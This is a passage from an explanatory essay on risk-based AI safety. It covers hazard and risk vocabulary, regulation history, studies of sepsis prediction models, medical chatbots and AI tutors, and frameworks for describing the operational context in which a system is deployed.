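# Risk-based approaches to AI safety: operational contexts and stakeholders

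## What a risk-based approach to AI safety is

A risk-based approach to AI safety matches the strictness of safeguards and rules to how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Software that helps a court decide on bail requires testing, record-keeping and human checks, while a program that suggests films requires much less. In the policy essay *Navigating AI Safety*, Misra and Mitra (2024) give the usual reasoning that the risks of AI applications vary with their context, purpose and design, so oversight should vary too. They rate recommendation engines as low risk, systems for education as medium risk, and systems for healthcare, criminal justice and self-driving cars as the highest risk.

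Ranking AI systems by sector groups together systems with very different risks. "Healthcare", for example, covers both a program that books appointments and a program that sets insulin doses. A risk-based approach depends on establishing what someone must know about a system before they can give it a level of risk. This requires some vocabulary, most of which safety engineers developed for machines and chemicals.

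### Hazard, harm and risk

The standard definitions of hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for workplace safety, illustrates the difference with a wet floor, where the water is the hazard. Mopping up the water removes both the hazard and the risk, while blocking off the corridor only reduces the risk, because the water is still there but hardly anyone can slip on it.

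According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. When a floor is wet, conditions other than the water affect each of these factors: a busy corridor raises exposure, worn soles make a slip more likely, and a handrail gives the walker a chance to recover.

One AI example is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used such software for 7,545 notes. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Of the checked drafts, 18% left out something the physician would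 have included, and 11.5% contained something the software had made up. Most errors were mild to moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One such error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

| Term | Meaning | Wet floor | AI-drafted clinic note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to someone's life, health, rights, livelihood or property, or to the environment | A broken hip | Bleeding caused by aspirin the doctor never advised |
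| Hazard | A condition of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm | The water | The false instruction in the draft |
| Exposure | How many people meet the hazard, and how often | Everyone who uses the corridor | Patients whose care draws on the notes |
| Likelihood | The probability that the hazard leads to harm | The chance that someone slips and falls | The chance that the doctor misses the error and someone acts on it |
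| Severity | How bad the harm is | A bruise, or a fracture | A needless blood test, or a dangerous dose |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity taken together | Low in an empty corridor, higher outside a ward for frail patients | Depends on the error, the patient and the checking |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place | Someone steps past the barrier | An error survives the doctor's review |

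The definition of harm in the table is wider than the one in the ISO/IEC guide, which covers health, property and the environment. The wider definition is necessary for AI because a hiring program that wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, leaves that person worse off without injuring anyone.

The 5.3% figure measures the hazard. Harm follows only if the physician misses the error and somebody then relies on the note. Taylor and colleagues have partial evidence on whether physicians miss errors. Among 960 drafts for which the software vendor could supply editing data, physicians left 14.9% unedited, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Multiplying 5.3% by 14.9% would not give a reliable rate of serious errors in patients' records, because physicians may well have left alone exactly those drafts that needed no correction.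 The ratings are also uncertain because the physicians were volunteers who judged drafts from their own consultations.

Even a good probability is ambiguous without a stated unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a 40% chance of rain, where the listener cannot be sure which events the forecaster is counting. With the clinic notes, too, the same risk can be counted in different ways. If the rated drafts are typical of the pilot, a 5.3% rate of seriously flawed drafts means about nine for a physician with the median number of notes (169), and about 400 across the whole pilot. A hospital board might react quite differently to each of these three figures, although they describe the same hazard.

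The simplest way to combine likelihood with severity is to multiply them. Khlaaf (2023) does this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, following practice in system safety engineering. In one example, a language model's biased output harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", a band that covers a hundredfold range, from one in a thousand to one in ten. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood for AI as an unsolved problem. Multiplication can also give a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same score. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words as ISO/IEC but does not specify how to combine the two parts, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that the law implies looking at severity first.

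Residual risk can determine whether a model is used for a task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taipei Medical University connected Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the nursing software of three hospitals to draft nurses' end-of-shift handover notes. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using the model for those, and the software now shows the recorded temperatures directly. They kept the model for summarising radiology reports, where it seemed more reliable, though they did not formally measure the quality of its text.

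The direct display removed the hazard, as the mop did, while the nurse's check only guarded against it, like the barrier in the corridor. ISO/IEC put safe design first, then guards, then information for users, because guards fail and people ignore instructions.

A risk-based approach does not make a system safe in the everyday sense of the word. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, meaning risk above what society accepts in a given context. They advise writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers take "safe" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

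### Models, systems and who is responsible for them

The Taipei case also shows why people in the field distinguish between a "model" and a "system". A model is the trained component, in this case Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system is the model together with its interface, tools, data, safeguards and procedures. In Taipei, these included the nursing software, the prompts, the patient databases and the nurse's confirmation. The model produced the invented temperature, and the hospitals addressed the problem by changing the system.

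*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capabilities from risks, classing capabilities as sources of risk. Developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. To assess the risk from a capability, an assessor has to trace how it would lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.

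Two roles also matter: the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In California, the software vendor was the provider and the university's health system was the deployer, and each held part of the information an assessor would want. The vendor had the editing data, but technical problems kept it from supplying most of them note by note. The physicians knew which errors could hurt a patient. In Taipei, the university filled both roles because it built and used the system, with Google supplying the model.

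The Californian physicians used their rating form to carry out a risk assessment, a method for finding, rating and reporting risks. HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the core of an assessment as finding the hazards, then deciding how likely it is that someone could be harmed and how seriously. Risk management is the continuing process around the assessment, in which an organisation chooses safeguards, checks whether they work and assesses again. Khlaaf complains that people in AI often conflate the two. The distinction matters because an assessment can go out of date. The Californian ratings describe one product in July and August 2024. They could become obsolete if the software is updated or if physicians come to trust the drafts and stop reading them closely, which is why Taylor and colleagues want hospitals to keep tracking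 how much physicians edit.

### Meeting the specification and doing no harm

Safety engineers hold that a system can do what its makers wanted and still be unsafe. Khlaaf illustrates this with two requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car must get into the appropriate lane for an upcoming turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared, which is about a quarter of the deceleration in an emergency stop.

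A car that cuts across a motorcyclist to reach its turning lane meets the first requirement, which concerns the trip, but breaks the second, which concerns people who have no part in the trip. If the car stays in its lane and misses the turn, it meets the second requirement but breaks the first. Because the first requirement covers only the trip, an engineer can't derive the second from it and has to ask who else is on the road.

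Khlaaf applies the distinction to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human values and goals. In Khlaaf's view, alignment is a kind of system requirement because it states what people want from the system, and developers who treat it as the whole of safety can excuse themselves from looking for harm caused by a well-intentioned system. An alignment researcher could answer that human values, properly understood, include not running motorcyclists off the road. That seems right, and part of the disagreement is about definitions. But Khlaaf has a reply that does not depend on definitions: however good the intention behind a system, its complexity and scale will produce hazards that nobody thought of when stating the intention, so somebody still has to look for them, which is the purpose of a risk assessment.

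*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates these activities. It puts defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified in different research areas, and it covers risk assessment in a different chapter from both.

### Risk-based regulation

Governments use the same vocabulary to decide where to send inspectors. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, start from a practical problem: regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm all the time. They have always had to choose. A risk-based regulator makes the choice openly, and begins with the risks it wants to control, where a traditional one begins with the rules it has to enforce. Black and Baldwin identify the elements that such schemes share, which Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*,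 restates as five tasks:

1. Define the risk, and to whom or what it is a risk. European meat inspection, for instance, concerns risk to public health.
2. Set the level of risk that is tolerable. Politics often settles this in practice, and a regulator may discover after an accident that the public would tolerate less than it had assumed.
3. Assess the risk. Regulators look at the dangers inherent in a firm's business and at how well its managers control them. Environmental regulators lean on numbers, while British food inspectors rely mainly on judgement.
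4. Put firms or activities into categories. Some regulators use three, like traffic lights; Britain's Financial Services Authority had fifteen.
5. Link the categories to resources, so that inspections and enforcement go where the risk is highest. Black and Baldwin add that resources do not always follow the scores.

The approach took hold in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, and safety was only part of the reason. *The Attractions of Risk-based Regulation* (Hutter, 2005) traces it to a period when politicians accused regulators of burdening industry and wanted proof that regulators spent money well. Risk methods looked objective and came from business, so a deregulating government could not easily object to them. In 1988, the Health and Safety Executive set out an early version for nuclear power stations, under which employers should spend proportionately more to reduce higher risks.

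Risk-based regulation then spread abroad through food safety and finance. The European Union adopted risk-based meat inspection after the "mad cow disease" scandal, and abattoirs and farmers now share information about hazards such as *Salmonella*. Australia's financial regulator began to adopt a risk-based approach in 1999, according to Fry, and drew on Canadian and British models. In 2005 an official review urged every British regulator to take a risk-based approach. Banks collapsed within a few years, and Black and Baldwin record a widespread view that risk-based regulation had failed to protect the public. The collapse shows a weakness that AI regulation inherits, because a risk-based regulator sends few inspectors to a danger its assessors have underrated. It does not show that regulators should ignore risk when they set priorities.

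The approach then spread to AI, most prominently through the EU's AI Act, which sets different duties for different classes of AI system. By then the label was used broadly. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish "risk regulation", where risk is the reason for having rules, from a "risk-based approach", where the size of the risk determines how strict the rules are. The AI Act does both. Hutter found that some agencies had reorganised themselves around risk, while others had borrowed a few tools and the language. Fry concludes that no single agreed set of practices defines the approach. The word "risk" also has more than one meaning, which is why OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, publishes its own glossary. Touzet and colleagues point out that another widely used international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad. A company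 using that definition may count a lawsuit as a risk but overlook harm to patients.

All the schemes require somebody to carry out the third task, assessment, before their categories mean anything, and this matters more than their differences. A meat inspector can test a carcass for bacteria, but Fry argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate either the probability of a bad outcome or its impact. Even for a modest use such as drafting clinic notes, the share of flawed drafts doesn't account for how carefully the doctor reads them or what happens to the patient next.

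## Why the same AI system carries different risks in different settings

The argument for assessing AI systems one setting at a time has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk from a system combines how likely it is to cause harm with how severe that harm would be.
2. Likelihood and severity both depend on the cases the system meets, the people who use it and the institution that acts on its output.
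3. A system therefore has no single level of risk that holds across settings.

The first premise is the standard definition of risk. The second is a factual claim, and any part of it could be false. For example, a medical model might err equally often on every kind of patient, or experts and beginners might get equally good results from a chatbot.

Differences in risk between settings matter only if they are large enough that safeguards suited to one setting would be too weak or wasteful in another. A spelling checker is probably a little riskier in a pharmacy than in a primary school, but the difference is too small to justify separate rules. Some systems may also carry a similar risk in every setting, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon wherever it runs.

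### The cases a system meets

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with record-keeping software, also sells a model that predicts sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025.

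Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Three of their measures matter most here:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags.
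- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really do develop sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity start from patients whose outcome is already known. A nurse looking at an alert doesn't know the outcome and wants to know how likely the alert is to be right, which is the positive predictive value. That depends on the base rate, meaning how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients:

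positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For each site, Wong and colleagues picked the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, 4.1% of visits involved sepsis, so in every 10,000 visits the model caught 246 of the 410 sepsis cases. With a specificity of 0.83, it also wrongly flagged 17% of the other 9,590 visits, or about 1,630. Only 246 of the about 1,876 alerts, or 13%, were therefore correct.

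The same calculation for all four sites gives the following figures. The recomputed shares differ slightly from the published ones because the inputs are rounded.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| True alerts per 10,000 visits | 246 | 384 | 210 | 108 |
| False alerts per 10,000 visits | 1,630 | 1,123 | 579 | 393 |
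| Missed cases per 10,000 visits | 164 | 256 | 140 | 72 |
| Share of alerts that are true, recomputed | 13% | 25% | 27% | 22% |
| Share of alerts that are true, as published | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

An alert at OHSU was twice as likely to be right as an alert at Michigan, partly because sepsis was more common at OHSU. If Michigan had OHSU's sepsis rate, with its own specificity unchanged, the share of true alerts there would rise from 13% to 19%. The rest of the gap comes from OHSU's higher specificity.

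The last row of the table gives the AUROC, the figure that developers most often quote. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than at OHSU because so few of its patients had sepsis. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, and MetroHealth's specificity had stayed the same, about half of its alerts would have been true.

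No hospital clearly faced the greatest risk. OHSU had the most trustworthy alerts by the published figures, but it also had the most missed cases per 10,000 visits, three and a half times as many as MetroHealth. Michigan had the most false alarms. A hospital worried about staff who stop responding to alerts would rank the four sites differently from one worried about patients the model never flags.

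An important limitation of this comparison is that each site tuned the model to records of its own past patients before switching it on, so Wong and colleagues compared versions of the same product rather than identical models. The thresholds also differed, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Some of the variation might come from the tuning.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoid this problem. They ran the untuned version at three hospitals in the Boston area, with one threshold for everybody, and hid the alerts from staff so that the alerts could not affect care. The results still changed with the patients:

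| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 67.8% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 22.9% | 13.7% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which on its own would make alerts more trustworthy. But the model also raised a false alarm on nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis, which outweighed the higher base rate and made alerts less trustworthy for that group. Among younger patients, it rarely raised a false alarm but missed about two-thirds of the cases. A hospital with mostly younger patients would therefore need to guard against missed cases, and one with mostly older patients against false alarms, even though both used the same software with the same settings.

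A change of patients alters a test's sensitivity and specificity as well as the base rate, though people often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward in someone already ill with something else. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan, which takes many complicated cases.

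Other sepsis models show a similar spread. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913. They also estimated that a comparable model would probably score between 0.660 and 0.983 in a new setting. A hospital that bought a sepsis model based on the average could get an excellent model or a poor one. The studies tested different models, so the setting doesn't account for the whole range. Several also reused the same public datasets, so the 34 results are not fully independent.

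### The people who use it

Sepsis alerts go to trained staff, but anyone can ask a chatbot about a headache. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people do. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups could each consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

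When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. All the groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care, and most of their choices were wrong.

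People often didn't give the model all the relevant symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. People added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. With incomplete information, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model.

People were also poor at picking out the right answer when the model gave it to them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions people wrote down at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

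The models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than the people using them. By rough subtraction, about 26 of those points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34, more than half, were lost after it had done so.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

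Developers could not easily have predicted these results with the usual tests. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it in the study scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

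These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the 34.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how people fare with a chatbot today. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but leave open whether people will get better answers. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, would probably help when people give incomplete information. It is less clear that stronger medical knowledge would help people choose between suggestions, since the older models usually offered a correct one.

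A trial with medical students had a very different outcome. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students at a German university three written cases of rheumatic disease. Students who could use GPT-4o as well as ordinary sources put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who had only the ordinary ones. They did slightly better than the model on its own (71.6%).

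One of the groups in the British study also used GPT-4o, so a better model probably doesn't explain the contrast. The students knew some medicine, and half of them asked the model follow-up questions. They also had to follow rules that a member of the public at home does not have. The researchers supplied a standard prompt, told the students to enter the whole case, and made them try again if they left anything out. This almost eliminated the problem of missing symptoms.

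The two trials still differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the users. The students had to name one disease, while the British participants had to name any relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. The students also used the ChatGPT website some months later, possibly with an updated version of the model, and worked on only three cases, all with typical symptoms.

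Medical training did not fully protect the students from the model's mistakes in one case, which described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before consulting the model, 73.5% of the students in the GPT-4o group had the right diagnosis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood, and afterwards only 52.9% of the students were right. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer. They could do this because they knew enough to find the suggestion odd, and many patients would not know enough.

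### The institution that acts on the output

The usefulness of a sepsis alert depends on what the hospital has its staff do in response. Wong and colleagues calculated that if the hospital uses alerts to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, staff would have to look at between four and eight alerts to find one real case, depending on the site. The number rises to between 21 and 35 if the hospital wants staff to find patients who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The watchlist might be practical on a ward where responding urgently to alerts would exhaust the nurses.

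Many hospitals reduce alerts by muting them for some hours after the first one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on their Boston data. They judged each prediction by what happened in the following eight hours, which is a harder test than checking whether the model ever flagged a patient before sepsis began. Muting lowered the average AUROC on this test from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the mute then blocks the later, correct alert.

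The muting result is the clearest evidence for the institutional part of the second premise, because only the hospital's rule changed while the model and the patients stayed the same. However, the result comes from a simulation, which could not capture whether an early alert in a real hospital might lead a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

The speed of a hospital's laboratory also matters. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless it has the result of a complete blood count, a routine blood test. At Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 9.8% at Emory. These patients had no usable score in time. Wong and colleagues point to differences in how quickly hospitals can draw and process blood.

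Outside medicine, three randomised trials tested different ways of adopting AI tutors in schools and universities. The trials are relevant to risk as well as benefit because a tutor that lowers students' marks harms their prospects. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 60th percentile.

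Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions and rarely gives solutions. Teachers received a day of training. In each lesson they introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a class discussion and summed up. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and students who were already strong gained more. The report attributes the gains to the teachers as much as to the technology.

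*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, in Tennessee schools. The schools set aside daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind in maths to use it, but let the pupils decide whether to ask it for help. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

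Instructors at the University of Maryland gave students access to an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that drew on their course materials. The university planned to offer it to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked for a trial first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations where they could compare sections of the same course. Students with access also participated much less in online coursework. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

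| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khanmigo | Assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Unit of random assignment | Classrooms | Year groups within schools | Instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
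| Comparison | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | Courses without the assistant |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 on final grades in same-course sections |

The trials can't establish that AI tutors work when teachers run the lesson and fail when students use them alone. They tested three products on students of different ages, in different countries and for different lengths of time, and they measured different outcomes against different alternatives. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the tutor was compared with ordinary lessons in crowded schools, while many of the Tennessee pupils in the comparison group already had good practice software. Any of these differences could have produced some of the variation in results.

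The Maryland result is also open to doubt. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and argues that a tool so few students used could hardly have lowered average grades so much. The effect across all courses was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The assistant also did little tutoring, since it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the semester with it set to guide students towards an answer.

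AI tools can also succeed at universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. This fits the idea that the instructor's role matters, but again the tools were different.

A better test would keep the product the same and change only how a school uses it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee, who all used the same maths practice website. The researchers randomly chose which pupils had an AI tutor and, separately, which had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The three-in-a-row rule gave pupils a reason to understand their mistakes, because copying an answer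 would not help them with the next question.

Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on material they had practised first. The rule without the tutor produced no clear gain. This supports the claim that the surrounding rules affect what a tutor achieves, but only modestly, because the difference was only marginally significant and came from one short exercise in one school district.

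More human support doesn't always solve the problem of low use. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which younger pupils used an AI reading platform either alone or with an adult who encouraged them. Nearly half of the pupils working alone never used it, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Encouragement from an adult raised engagement by 71% to 80%, but this added only one to four minutes of use a week.

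The evidence for the second premise is strongest for cases, because Tuttle and colleagues kept the model and the threshold the same. It is fairly strong for users, because Bean and colleagues compared the same models with and without people. It is weaker for institutions. There is good reason to think that rules and routines change the results, but the tutoring trials don't show by how much.

### How much better models would change

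Someone could accept all this and still think the problem is temporary. Much of the variation in risk comes from model mistakes, and models are improving quickly. A good enough model might work well everywhere, and assessing each setting separately would then be a waste of effort.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best. The second version did better at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, and the gap between sites was about half as large. Epic offered local tuning with the second version, which may explain part of this improvement.

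The share of alerts that were true followed a different pattern. It ranged from 7% to 14% across sites with the first version and from 13% to 26% with the second. The share roughly doubled, but it was still about twice as high at the best site as at the worst.

Base rates are a large part of the reason. Suppose a much better model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% at every hospital. About 45% of its alerts would be true at MetroHealth, where the base rate is 1.8%, and about 75% at OHSU, where it is 6.4%. False alarms would be few and almost equally common at both hospitals, at just under 200 per 10,000 visits, so the better model would remove that difference. But it would still miss 18 cases per 10,000 visits at MetroHealth and 64 at OHSU. OHSU would have about three and a half times as many missed cases per visit with any model that misses the same fraction of cases at both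 hospitals, however small that fraction is.

This arithmetic applies to every model except a perfect one, and a perfect sepsis model is unlikely because some patients' infections will not yet have left any trace in their records.

Better models could reduce the differences in risk between users. A chatbot that asked for missing symptoms and gave consistent advice would narrow the gap between a medical student and a worried parent. Some of the improvement would come from changes to the system around the model. For example, Khan Academy has changed Khanmigo so that it starts automatically during practice, because pupils were not opening it themselves. Users would still differ in whether they can recognise a wrong answer, and they might get worse at it, since people have less reason to check a model that is nearly always right.

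A better model also can't provide a fallback, which is whatever catches an error after the model makes it. In a hospital, the fallback is the doctors and nurses, who look for sepsis whether or not an alert appears. Wong and colleagues found that in the cases the model caught, it was ahead of the staff by a median of 7.1 hours at Michigan and 1.4 hours at Emory. If the model had missed those patients, the typical delay would have been much longer at Michigan, so the same error could have done more harm there.

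The base rate affects how likely harm is, while its severity depends on who is there to notice an error. Improving a model makes errors rarer, but the consequences of those that remain still depend on who is there. A hospital patient with a bleed around the brain will probably be seen by a nurse within hours, but someone at home with the same condition, whose chatbot has told them to lie down in a dark room, may not be seen by anyone until it is too late.

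## How to describe an operational context

Assessing an AI system in its setting requires a written description of that setting. Product lawyers, safety engineers, developers of self-driving cars and researchers on advanced AI each have their own way of writing one. Their descriptions overlap, but each leaves out facts that an assessor may need.

### Four kinds of description

Product law uses a product's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider states them in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For a sepsis model, the intended purpose might be to alert hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. It would not cover how quickly a particular hospital's laboratory processes blood, which the provider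 doesn't know.

Engineers call the circumstances in which people will operate a product its context of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes assessment in context as the traditional method of safety engineering. For a syringe pump, an engineer starts from a hazard such as the wrong dosage rate and works back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. Developers do much of this analysis, and independent reviewers check it. In many industries the result is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The method requires access to the design, which a hospital doesn't have when it buys a closed AI product. Engineers have also traditionally concentrated on physical harm, so their description of a context might leave out harm to someone's rights or livelihood.

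The operational design domain, a concept from automated driving, is a written description of the conditions under which a vehicle's designers expect it to work properly, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. Its main advantage is that it states where those conditions end. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, and a developer who has written down the limits can test the car near them. But a list of roads and weather doesn't cover the people involved or the company that runs the cars.

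Researchers who study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use the term "deployment environment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's use case and the technical and institutional context in which the system operates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list that also includes users' demographics, applicable regulations and the available means of oversight.

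No one in particular is responsible for describing a deployment environment. The deployer knows most of the facts because it connects the system to its own software, but it depends on the developer for information about how the system behaves. That information is often limited for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, found that only two, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports its safety tests.

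| | Intended purpose | Context of use | Operational design domain | Deployment environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Product law | Safety engineering | Automated driving | Frontier AI |
| Usual author | Provider | Developer, with independent reviewers | Developer | Nobody in particular, though the deployer knows most |
| Main contents | The use the provider has in mind, with its conditions | The product, the people near it, the hazards and the controls | The conditions in which designers expect the system to work | The use case, the connected systems and the institution |
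| Typical gaps | Local staff and equipment, and uses the provider did not plan | Harm other than physical injury | People and institutions | People who are exposed to errors but do not use the system |

### Extending the operational design domain to AI in general

Khlaaf proposes an operational design domain for every kind of AI system, with five categories in place of roads and weather. The categories are meant as a starting point, and an organisation can add its own. The table applies them to software that drafts clinic notes, like the product in the Californian pilot. The entries in the last column are illustrative.

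| Category | What it records | Software that drafts clinic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, from a list of 17 that includes health, law, finance and defence | Health: notes of consultations |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, owns, labels data for or is the subject of the system, and the role of any human overseer | The physician who edits, the patient whose words the software processes, the vendor |
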